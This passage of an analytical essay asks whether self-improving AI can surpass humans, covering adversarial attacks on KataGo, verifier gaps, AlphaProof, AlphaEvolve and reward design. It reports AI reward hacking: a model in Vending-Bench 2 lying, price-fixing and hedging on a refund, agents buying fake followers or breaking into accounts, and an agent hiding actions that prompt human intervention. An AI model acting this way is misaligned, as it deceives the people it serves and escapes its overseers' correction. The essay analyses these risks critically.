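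These results show that a system can surpass all human play through self-play, without human examples. They are weaker evidence that human data holds a system back. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design only to predict expert moves. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting what people would play, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. But AlphaGo Master, which learned from human games before training by self-play, also became superhuman. Its 89–11 loss to AlphaGo Zero can't be attributed to its use of human games, because it also used hand-built features that AlphaGo Zero did not.

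In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh said the result suggests that AI based on reinforcement learning can far outperform AI that relies on human expertise. That is a fair reading for Go if "relies on" means imitating humans without further practice.

### What the games supplied for free

The programs began with no knowledge of strategy, but the games themselves helped them a great deal, in four ways. Premises 2 to 4 assume that other domains can provide similar help.

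AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of Go, so it did not have to learn what a move would do to the board. Its search used the rules to generate each position, list the legal moves and score finished games. A system that plans a chemical synthesis or a sales campaign has no such rules, but it can learn to predict what its actions will do. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, used a learned model to plan in Go, chess and shogi. But it still practised in games that followed exact rules, so it could easily correct its model.

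The programs relied on a **fast simulator**. The 1,600 simulations behind a single move took 0.4 seconds. If each were a day-long laboratory experiment, running them one after another would take more than four years. This matters for premises 2 and 4 because a slow check, even a reliable one, limits how many attempts a loop can learn from.

The rules of a game settle who won at any level of play, which is premise 2 in its ideal form. Premise 3 is also easier to satisfy, because winning is the goal itself, not a stand-in for it. In the theoretical paper *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki (2025) attributes the difference between AlphaGo Zero and language models largely to Go having a noiseless verifier, which open-ended domains lack. He derives a condition under which improvement should be expected, based on how noisy the generator and the verifier are, but he doesn't show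 that useful verifiers outside games must be too noisy to meet it.

Self-play gives a program **an opponent of matching strength**, because a copy of the program improves exactly as fast as it does. In Go without draws, one side always scores +1 and the other −1, so every game provides a success and a failure to learn from. This comes close to satisfying premise 4 for a two-player game. The difficulty of curing a disease or proving a theorem doesn't change to match the solver's ability, so researchers have tried to build self-play for language models by having them set problems for themselves.

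A program that trains against a copy of itself has an equal opponent, but one with the same blind spots, so neither side is likely to steer the game towards positions that expose them.

### How weak players beat a superhuman program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such blind spots in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The researchers trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but could not see or change the weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

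The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules a few stray enemy stones can stop an area from counting as territory. Human players would normally agree to remove stones that cannot survive. So even Go's exact score can differ from what people would call winning. But KataGo had trained under these rules, so passing early was still a mistake.

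When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary with about 14% as much compute as was used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

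| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations per move, and 10 million simulations take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. So more search helped, but no practical amount removed the weakness. The last two rates come from only 50 games each.

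This adversary was bad at Go and lost to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and learned its strategy. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players have used the same attack on several other leading Go programs.

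KataGo beats the best people when they play normal Go, and people had used it since 2019 without anyone exploiting these flaws, as far as Wang and colleagues know. The flaws therefore don't show that it was never superhuman. But "better than the best people at Go" is an incomplete description because it leaves out which opponents count. A program can play very well on average and still make a mistake that an amateur would avoid. How much this matters in other tasks depends on whether a person or an optimisation process is searching for such mistakes.

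The experiment also supports the case for learning from feedback, because the adversary, with only a measurable goal and an environment to learn from, found a strategy that years of public use had not revealed.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. That was enough to defeat the existing adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a variation on the same attack to win 47% of games against an updated KataGo running 4,096 simulations.

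Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including one by KataGo's own developers. Against that defence, a new adversary beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 simulations, using an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Another adversary beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 simulations, again by capturing a ring of stones.

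For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat it. The final KataGo played well against every earlier adversary, but the last one, trained with about a quarter as much computing, won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A separate attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

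The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a transformer to professional level by self-play, but it lost 78% of its games to an adversary at 65,536 simulations.

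Training against a known attack works and takes little compute, but the program learned to defend only against the rings it had seen. It still failed against rings of a slightly different shape, which people find no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, since practice against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. They have not proved this, and a deeper transformer or a much larger collection of attacks might fix the problem.

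### Games that go in circles

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Rock, paper, scissors has the same structure, which can trap self-play training in a cycle. A player trained to beat rock learns paper, the next learns scissors to beat paper, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so the training record looks like steady progress.

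One remedy is to train against all earlier versions at once. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of past strategies produced this way converges to a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. AlphaGo Zero's training curve rose smoothly without this method. But the KataGo results show that circles can persist well above human level, although some researchers had argued that they become rare in games like Go as players improve.

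Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind expected that programs learning StarCraft II, a video game of economies and armies, by self-play could cycle through strategies without getting better. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes the league in which they trained AlphaStar to avoid this. The main agents played against themselves and against past members of the league, with more games against the opponents that gave them the most trouble. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Wang and colleagues later looked for weaknesses in KataGo in a similar way, but after it had been trained.

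AlphaStar also went back to using human data. The game offers roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and a good strategy may take thousands of steps to show results. An agent that fights well with ground troops, for example, will do worse when it first tries aircraft, so trial and error pushes it back to ground troops before it learns to use aircraft well. The researchers therefore started every agent by imitating recorded human games, and penalised agents during later training for straying too far from human choices. Some agents also earned rewards for following strategies from those games.

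AlphaStar ranked above 84% of ranked human players when trained by imitation alone. The finished system ranked above 99.8%, which is exceptional but does not make it better than the best people. In a smaller experiment on one map, a version trained with all the human data rated 1,540 and one trained with none rated 149, on a scale where a player that never acts rates 0. A longer run might have narrowed that gap. AlphaStar's opponents did not know who they were facing, so the researchers did not measure how it would perform against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

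StarCraft, like Go, has a simulator and an undisputed winner, but human examples became valuable again because the game hides information and good strategies are much harder to find. Most real-world goals also lack a simulator or an undisputed measure of success, so success from random play in Go is a poor guide to how much human data a system learning from feedback would need for those goals.

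## Checking answers that no person could have produced

Outside games, no rules determine the winner, so premise 2 requires another way to recognise a good answer that no person could have produced. The main reason for optimism is that checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. In a 4-by-4 sudoku, for example, each row, column and 2-by-2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4. Anyone can check a finished grid by looking at those 12 groups, without knowing how the solver filled it in. Larger puzzles take only a little more work to check, but every known method of solving them can take vastly more.

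### The generation–verification gap

Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap, the amount by which a system is better at judging answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned it into something they could measure. Let *f* be the model that writes the answers and *J*(*f*) their average quality, which is simply the model's accuracy if every answer is either right or wrong. A judge *g*, which can be the same model, scores each answer. The researchers then reweight the answers so that those with higher scores count for more, and measure the average quality again. The gap is the gain:

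$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here *û<sub>g</sub>* is the judge's score, and *w* converts it into a weight. In most of the experiments, *w* was 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so reweighting just meant discarding low-scoring answers.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 24 wrong, so 57% of what it keeps is right. The gap is the increase from 40% to 57%, or 17 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however accurate its original answers were. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In this example, the model could improve by at most 60 points, so the relative gap is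 about 29%.

They tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged them. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models showed no gap with almost all judging methods. Medium and large models showed a gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict. With some judging methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used to train the model.

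Results for other tasks varied much more, as the figures for the Qwen-2 models show.

| Parameters | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap (points) | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 16.99 |

Having models judge their own answers to trivia questions barely improved accuracy at any model size, because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. A sudoku is in theory much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models could take advantage of this. The 72-billion-parameter model roughly tripled its accuracy, to about 26%, when the grids it judged wrong were discarded. The smaller models could not reliably apply the rules even to a finished grid.

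Song and colleagues also paired different models as producer and judge. The gap widened with a more capable judge but narrowed with a more capable producer, because the producer's remaining errors were harder to spot. This is a problem for a self-improvement loop, because the producer is supposed to keep getting better.

### When most attempts are wrong

Hard problems also require more accurate verifiers, because most of a model's attempts at them are wrong. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones. About two thirds of the accepted answers are therefore wrong, even though the verifier classified 98% of the attempts correctly.

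In general, if a share *p* of attempts is right, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of right answers and *b* of wrong ones, then among accepted answers

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

For 90% of the accepted answers to be right in this example, the verifier could accept only about 0.11% of wrong answers. If one attempt in 10,000 were right, the limit would be about 0.0011%. Each tenfold drop in the success rate requires roughly a tenfold drop in the rate of false acceptances. Rejecting right answers, as the flawed programming tests in SWE-bench Verified did, matters less. Missing half of the right answers would reduce the ratio of right to wrong accepted answers only as much as doubling the false acceptances would.

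About two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to publish them or use them in engineering. They are still useful for training at first, because a model that learned to imitate them would go from 1% right to 34%. What happens next depends on the kind of mistakes the verifier makes. If it accepts a random 2% of wrong answers each time, a second round of filtering and training brings the model to about 96%. But if it always accepts the same wrong answers, those are the only wrong answers the model now gives, so the verifier accepts everything in the second round and the model stays at 34%.

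Adding more verifiers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Two checks that each let through 2% of wrong answers would together let through 0.04% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 2% if their mistakes were identical. For the largest Qwen-2 model, Song and colleagues found that requiring answers to pass three kinds of self-check raised the gap to about 3.7 points, from 2.5 for the best single check. Scores from different kinds of check were generally only weakly correlated, which helps explain why combining them worked.

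### What different verifiers can check

No verifier is accurate, cheap, fast and widely applicable all at once.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Cost and speed | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Almost never accepts an invalid proof | Usually cheap and fast | Claims that someone has stated formally |
| Test suite | Misses errors outside the cases tested | Usually cheap; seconds to hours | Programs |
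| Simulator | Depends on how well it matches reality | Seconds to many hours of computing | Systems that people can model well |
| Physical measurement | High for the quantity measured, with some noise | Often expensive; can take years | Anything with a measurable effect |
| Majority vote | Right when the most common answer is right | Several extra attempts per question | Questions with answers that a program can compare |
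| Model judge | Depends on the judge and the task | Cheap and fast | Almost anything written down |

Proof checkers and physical measurements suit premise 2 best, because they stay accurate as the system producing the answers becomes more capable, provided nobody is looking for faults in the equipment. Model judges can check by far the widest range of answers, but they are also the most likely to fall behind as that system improves. The fields in which superhuman answers are easiest to confirm are therefore a small and unrepresentative part of what superintelligence would have to cover.

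### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, the theorem-proving program that Silver and Sutton cite, is built around a proof checker called Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it combines a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. AlphaProof searches for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves. The statement still to be proved corresponds to the position on the board, and each step of the proof corresponds to a move. The search succeeds when nothing remains to be proved and Lean confirms that every step follows. The language model then trains on each verified proof, which helps it with harder problems.

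AlphaZero could always start a new game, but a theorem prover needs statements to prove, and few existed in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini, its language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to a Nature Asia press release on the research paper (*Nature*, November 2025), so each problem probably had many versions. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) calls the problems self-formulated, which fits their wording in Lean, but the mathematics came from problems written in ordinary language.

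The translations did not have to be accurate for AlphaProof to learn from them. It tried to prove or disprove each formal statement as written, and a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite claim, so finding a valid proof of it is still practice at proving theorems.

The program trained in this way for weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school students. It kept training during the contest, generating variations of the problems and learning from its proofs of them until it could solve the originals. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Students have two sessions of four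 and a half hours, while the systems needed minutes for one problem and up to three days for the others.

People supplied the original problems, the text the language model first learned from, and Lean with its library of existing mathematics. They also translated the six contest problems by hand, because in the contest, unlike in training, a proof of the wrong statement would have been useless. Two mathematicians marked the solutions under the contest's rules.

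AlphaProof was not superhuman, since 58 of the 609 contestants reached the gold-medal score. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that it is limited on other kinds of difficult problems. But Lean does not compare a proof with anything a person has written, so it can check a superhuman proof the same way it checks a student's. OpenAI's later Lean proofs of long-open problems relied on this kind of checking.

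### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by running and scoring them. The user supplies a first program, which can be crude, and an evaluation function, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The system keeps a database of programs it has tried. At each step it shows a language model some of them with their scores, and the model proposes a change to the code. The system then runs the new version, scores it and adds it to the database. New candidates go through easy tests first, and only the promising ones go on to slower, harder tests. The database also keeps a variety of programs so that the search doesn't focus only on refining a single idea.

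AlphaEvolve builds up a stock of better programs while its language models' weights stay fixed. It has no step that trains the models on those programs, so it is not a full self-improvement loop. Its results show whether an automatic check can pick out answers that are better than people's, but not whether a model could learn from them.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers that accounts for much of the computing in AI. The schoolbook method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice, once to blocks and once inside each block, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications (7 × 7). For 56 years nobody found a method that needed fewer, worked for ordinary numbers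 and could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and uses complex numbers. When applied six times over to matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, although multiplications are only part of the computation.

A computer can check such a scheme by expanding it and comparing every term with the true product. The evaluator first rounded the entries to whole or half numbers, which made the comparison exact. This check works equally well on a scheme that no mathematician would have thought of. The evaluator can recognise an improvement, but it cannot show that 48 multiplications is the minimum. Even for 3-by-3 matrices, where the best known scheme takes 23 multiplications, nobody knows the minimum.

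For 14 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known count of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of the gains were tiny, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

Google's data centres provided a test with a less exact verifier. A scheduler assigns each computing job to a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one, it cannot use what is left of the other. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for ranking the machines. If a job would take up a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

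$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

A machine scores −3 if the job would use half of each resource, and −5.25 if the job would use 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory. The first machine ranks higher under the rule because its leftover resources stay balanced.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google's engineers then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and later in the real data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Simulated results need to be confirmed by real measurements, and here the two agreed. A bad rule would also have done limited harm, because it only ranked machines already known to be able to run the job.

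Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system also sped up a central operation in training Gemini by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the Gemini models behind AlphaEvolve helped speed up their own training.

Most of the human knowledge went into the evaluation function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up on mathematical problems, says the user typically provides this function. Google DeepMind says most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to discover the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both can be true, since the problems that were quick to set up mostly came from mathematicians, including Terence Tao, who also advised on how to phrase them. Experts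 who start with a vaguer goal have to work out what they want to measure.

People also finished some of the checking. When AlphaEvolve sped up a component of the transformer, automatic tests compared the new code with the old on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. Novikov and colleagues limit the system's scope to tasks that don't need experiments by hand, which excludes much of biology and chemistry.

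### When a model judges itself

A model can judge its own answers when no outside check exists, but there is a simple argument that a loop built this way will stall. In each round, the model learns to stop giving answers that the judge can identify as wrong. Once those are gone, the judge can't distinguish good answers from bad ones among the rest, so the gap is zero and further rounds have nothing to select. A loop stalls for the same reason in the example above, where the verifier always accepts the same wrong answers.

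Song and colleagues repeatedly trained four Qwen-1.5 models, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on their own answers to school mathematics problems, using only the answers the models had judged correct. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it did not last noticeably longer in the larger models. For the two smallest models, part of the first round's gain came just from learning the required answer format. Over the rounds, the models became less likely to find at least one right answer among many attempts. The researchers suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

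Developers can also take the reward from the model's own confidence. In one version of the experiment, the judge's score was the probability the model gave the label "Correct", and the gap disappeared after a single round. This scoring pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%, while having the judge reason before its verdict improved accuracy a little on most questions. Rewarding confidence can reinforce what the model already knows, but it reinforces confident mistakes just as strongly.

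Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority vote can raise its accuracy only to that of the vote. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times, and half of its attempts overall are right. Its most common answer is right on 60 of the questions. Training can raise its accuracy from 50% to 60% by making it give its most common answer every time, but on the other 40 questions it loses any correct answers it used to give. Once every attempt matches the vote, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so training stops.

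**Self-correction**, in which a model rereads an answer and revises it, depends on the same ability to tell right from wrong. A model with no gap on a question has no sound basis for deciding which answers to revise, so it is liable to spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Models also tend to overrate their own answers. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model.

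These were small models by the standards of 2026, and current ones probably judge better. That could raise the level at which a self-judging loop stops improving, but it doesn't remove the reason it stops. But the stall argument doesn't apply to a loop that gets new information from outside. When AlphaProof submits a proof to Lean, or AlphaEvolve runs a program, the result can show that the model was wrong. Alhajir and colleagues and Silver and Sutton base their case on this kind of feedback, so the stall argument weakens their conclusion only for tasks where the environment gives no clear feedback.

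### The Evaluation Problem

There may be many such tasks on the way to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues list the Evaluation Problem as a possible bottleneck. Continued improvement needs feedback that gives frequent numerical scores, covers general intelligence instead of isolated tasks, still works above the human level, and can expand as fast as the systems it evaluates. Nobody knows how to build such feedback. Without it, they warn, self-improvement could stall, or degenerate as systems exploit bugs and quirks in their evaluators. People cannot provide this feedback themselves, because above the human level there are no human solutions to compare with, and human judges could not keep up.

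They suggest two ways forward. One is to create tests automatically, for example by having AI systems compete or having one set problems for another. The other is to use open-ended goals that require general intelligence, such as scientific progress. But feedback on scientific progress is sparse. Month-long projects that either succeed or fail, run one after another, give 12 results a year, while AlphaGo Zero had the results of 4.9 million games in three days. Running thousands of projects in parallel would help, though it would cost more, and a system still could not learn from a month's projects until the month was over.

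Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the Evaluation Problem would stop progress or only slow it. The problem is a much weaker objection to superhuman ability at one task than to superhuman general intelligence. For example, AlphaEvolve did not need a measure of general intelligence to find a better way to multiply matrices.

### Better judges

The simplest reply to the stall argument is to give the judge tools. Self-judgement added nothing on trivia because the judge had only the information the answerer had, but a judge that can look up the answer has more. A judge that runs a program can find mistakes it would miss by reading the code. Tools add outside feedback, but only on the parts of an answer they can check. For a legal brief, a search can confirm that the cited cases exist, but not that the argument would persuade a court.

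Another reply is to improve the judge along with the solver. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that rewrite their own code while the underlying language model stays the same. The judge is fixed for a period so that all solvers face the same standard, while challengers compete on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts. A challenger that beats the current judge on those examples replaces it for the next period, and the system deletes the scores that depended on the old judge. If every judge's measured accuracy is within two points of its true accuracy, a replacement can be at most four points worse than its predecessor.

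On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, agents built on GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting passed 82.1% of held-out tasks when a code reviewer evolved alongside them. The best agent from a search with fixed evaluation passed 75.0%, and Astra without either kind of search passed 68.8%. Programming tests still provided the ground truth, so the result shows that a learned judge can add to a good verifier, not that it can replace one. Scientific papers are closer to the difficult case because no test can score a new paper. With evolved reviewers, the share of generated papers that a review panel accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. But the panel consisted of AI judges, so nobody yet knows whether human experts would see the same improvement.

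The fixed examples keep the judges from drifting, but for papers and proofs they consist of human decisions and grades. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how good a judge can become. They try to get past this limit by also rewarding new judges for rejecting work that the previous judge accepted. In their experiments, this corrected the reviewer's bias in favour of AI-written papers and made it equally strict with human and AI authors. The method works as long as most of the papers the previous judge accepted were overrated. If the solver had started to write papers better than any human's, the same reward would train the judge to reject them.

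Debate and task decomposition are meant to help a weak judge check answers that it could not check unaided. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers. Suppose one presents an argument of 1,024 steps that the judge cannot follow as a whole, and the other claims that it contains a mistake. The first model states what it has established by the halfway point, and the critic says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. This works only if the critic can locate the mistake. A critic trained in the same way as its opponent may share its blind spots, much as KataGo shared blind spots with the copies of itself that it played against.

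Decomposition splits a task into parts small enough to check separately. Genewein and colleagues point to Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, which repeatedly breaks tasks down to build on the abilities of weaker models. However, small error rates add up. If an answer has 1,000 parts and each check is 99.9% reliable, with independent errors, there is only a 37% chance that every check is correct. Checking the parts is also only enough if correct parts guarantee a correct whole. This is true of a proof, but an economic policy can rest on a thousand accurate claims and still fail because of something none of them covers, and its results may take a decade to appear.

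## Choosing a reward that cannot be gamed

A verifier that is accurate on honest attempts can still fail when a model is trained on its scores. An honest wrong answer passes a check only by accident, but training makes whatever scores well more probable. If exploiting a flaw in the scoring scores higher than doing the task, the model is likely to find the flaw and then exploit it repeatedly. Premise 3 is that the reward stays tied to real success under this pressure. Alhajir and colleagues try to ensure this by taking human judgement out of the reward, while Silver and Sutton put some back in.

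### A number the system can influence but not control

Alhajir and colleagues ask for an unbounded number that the system "can influence but not control or game". They start from the principle that fitness beats truth in evolution, so a system that survives longer is better than one that scores higher on human tests. The number serves as both incentive and benchmark. They write that "a richer model is smarter than a poorer one", regardless of IQ.

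That follows only if ability alone can raise the number, and in all three of their examples other things can raise it too, to some degree. Luck affects disk space the least, but a system can still gain more of it by starting somewhere with more to take, or by repeating one method that already works.

Follower counts are much easier to raise without ability. One post may spread by chance, an account that starts with a million followers attracts more than an unknown one, and anyone with money can buy fake followers. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to grow an account. In seven it writes good posts and gains 100 followers per attempt, and in the eighth it buys 5,000. The mean is about 710, so the attempt that bought followers gets an advantage of about +4,290 and each of the others gets about −610. Training on these results would teach the model to stop writing good posts.

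Trading profit depends partly on luck and starting capital. Suppose a system beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points in its yearly results. After *T* years, the uncertainty in its average result is 20/√*T* points, so it would take 64 years for the 5-point edge to be twice the uncertainty. A system that makes many independent trades a day can show its skill much sooner, but picking the best performer from a large group makes the problem worse. Among 1,000 accounts traded without skill and with the same variation, the best would typically beat the market by about 65 points in a year, and a system retrained on that account's record would be learning from noise.

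Profit depends on starting capital as well as skill. A system that earns 5% on $10 million makes $500,000, while one that earns 50% on $10,000 makes only $5,000, though the second is probably more skilled. A developer could instead reward percentage returns, subtract the rise of the whole market, and correct for borrowed money and risk. These are sensible changes, but each requires a human to decide what counts as success, and the proposal was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

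Profit can also come from dishonesty. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 earned much more than earlier models. The February 2026 article *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* attributes this to lying, price-fixing and exploiting partners. The model promised one customer a $3.50 refund, then debated whether to pay it because every dollar counted. Some of the extra profit presumably came from better planning too, but the profit figure does not show how much.

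### When hacks count as success

Alhajir and colleagues openly accept much of this. They treat any reward hack as legitimate unless it edits the metric itself, so they count it as a success if an agent buys followers or breaks into its owner's other trading accounts.

If success just means a higher number, the two cannot diverge, so premise 3 is true almost by definition. But a higher number is then weaker evidence of greater intelligence, because it shows only that the system found some way to raise it, given its resources and surroundings. For example, a system could keep raising its follower count by buying fake followers, which gets no harder with repetition.

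A reasonable defence of the concession is that many hacks take skill and their targets respond. Platforms delete fake accounts and brokers tighten security, so easy tricks stop working and the system has to find harder ones. Evolution did not forbid cheating either. Where defenders respond quickly, this could well improve the system, although it gets better at beating defenders. Where a trick keeps working, the system is no longer under pressure to learn anything else.

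The one remaining rule, against editing the metric, is also less secure than it looks. Alhajir and colleagues argue that a model can never hack a trading balance or follower count because the behaviour of many people determines it. But the reward that reaches the training process is a record on a computer, which a superhuman programmer may find easy to alter even if a small model cannot. A metric that is safe in the first round may not be safe in the thousandth, because the protection would weaken as the loop made the system more capable.

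### The "reward is enough" hypothesis

Pursuing the number could produce intelligence even if the number does not measure it. Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, hypothesise in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward in an environment. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead rivals about where they are.

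"Reward is Enough" gives the example of an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To maximize its reward, the agent may have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, use vehicles, invent new technology and build a corporation. The paper concludes that whether general intelligence emerges may not depend much on the choice of reward, because almost any goal in a world as complex as ours demands similar abilities.

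If "Reward is enough" is right, a training loop does not need a reward that measures anything important. But the paper's argument concerns behaviour that *maximises* reward, while training only increases reward from its current level, by whatever route works first. In the paper's example, an agent rewarded for each pebble it collects might need many abilities to maximise its reward. If the pebble counter accepted the same pebble twice, the agent could score without limit and would need almost none of them. The hypothesis therefore depends on shortcuts being harder than the real task. The paper's list of pebble-collecting skills even includes quarrying stone to make new pebbles, which helps if the owner wants a large heap but games the reward if the owner wanted a cleared beach.

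Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless and complains that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. That is a little harsh, since supporters do point to AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames when rewarded only for winning. However, a board game is the easy case, because winning is the only way to collect the reward.

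In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to using a single number as the reward. One number can represent a weighted combination of goals, as Silver and colleagues note, but somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose a fitness assistant's daily reward is the user's steps in thousands plus hours of sleep. A user who walks 10,000 steps and sleeps eight hours scores 18, while one who walks 30,000 steps and sleeps three hours scores 33. Both signals are accurate and grounded, but the combination still rewards the assistant for harming the user.

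### Putting the user's judgement back

Silver and Sutton address the case of the exhausted walker with their two-level scheme. The user reports feeling terrible, and this feedback changes the reward function, perhaps by giving sleep more weight. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system. Under the same scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward of an agent that makes paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources.

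User feedback relies on human judgement, but it mostly avoids the limit that human judgement was said to place on ability, because the user judges results rather than methods. The agent can still discover exercise plans that no trainer would have approved.

Human ability again limits what AI can learn when users cannot judge the results. If a plan raises the risk of heart disease 20 years later, this year's satisfaction rating will not reflect it. The same is true of an economic policy whose benefits are visible and whose costs are spread thinly over millions of people. For goals like these, people can correct the reward function only to the extent that they can tell, with the instruments they have, that something is wrong.

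An agent can also influence user satisfaction. An assistant could raise it by making the user fitter, but also by setting easy targets or flattering the user. An agent that becomes better at everything else will probably become better at persuasion too. So the top level needs protection against gaming just as the lower level does, and the scheme has no third level to provide it.

*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), an essay that welcomes learning from experience, similarly objects that the scheme does not specify which observations should become rewards, which signal should prevail when two conflict, or how the reward function can adapt without the agent exploiting it. The essay adds that an agent that notices human concern could learn which actions cause people to intervene, then hide those actions. It also objects that rewards discard information. A failed test shows that something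 is wrong, an error message may show where, and a colleague can explain why, but a reward reduces all three to one number. Richer feedback would give the agent more to learn from, though gaming would still be possible.

### Goodhart's law, measured

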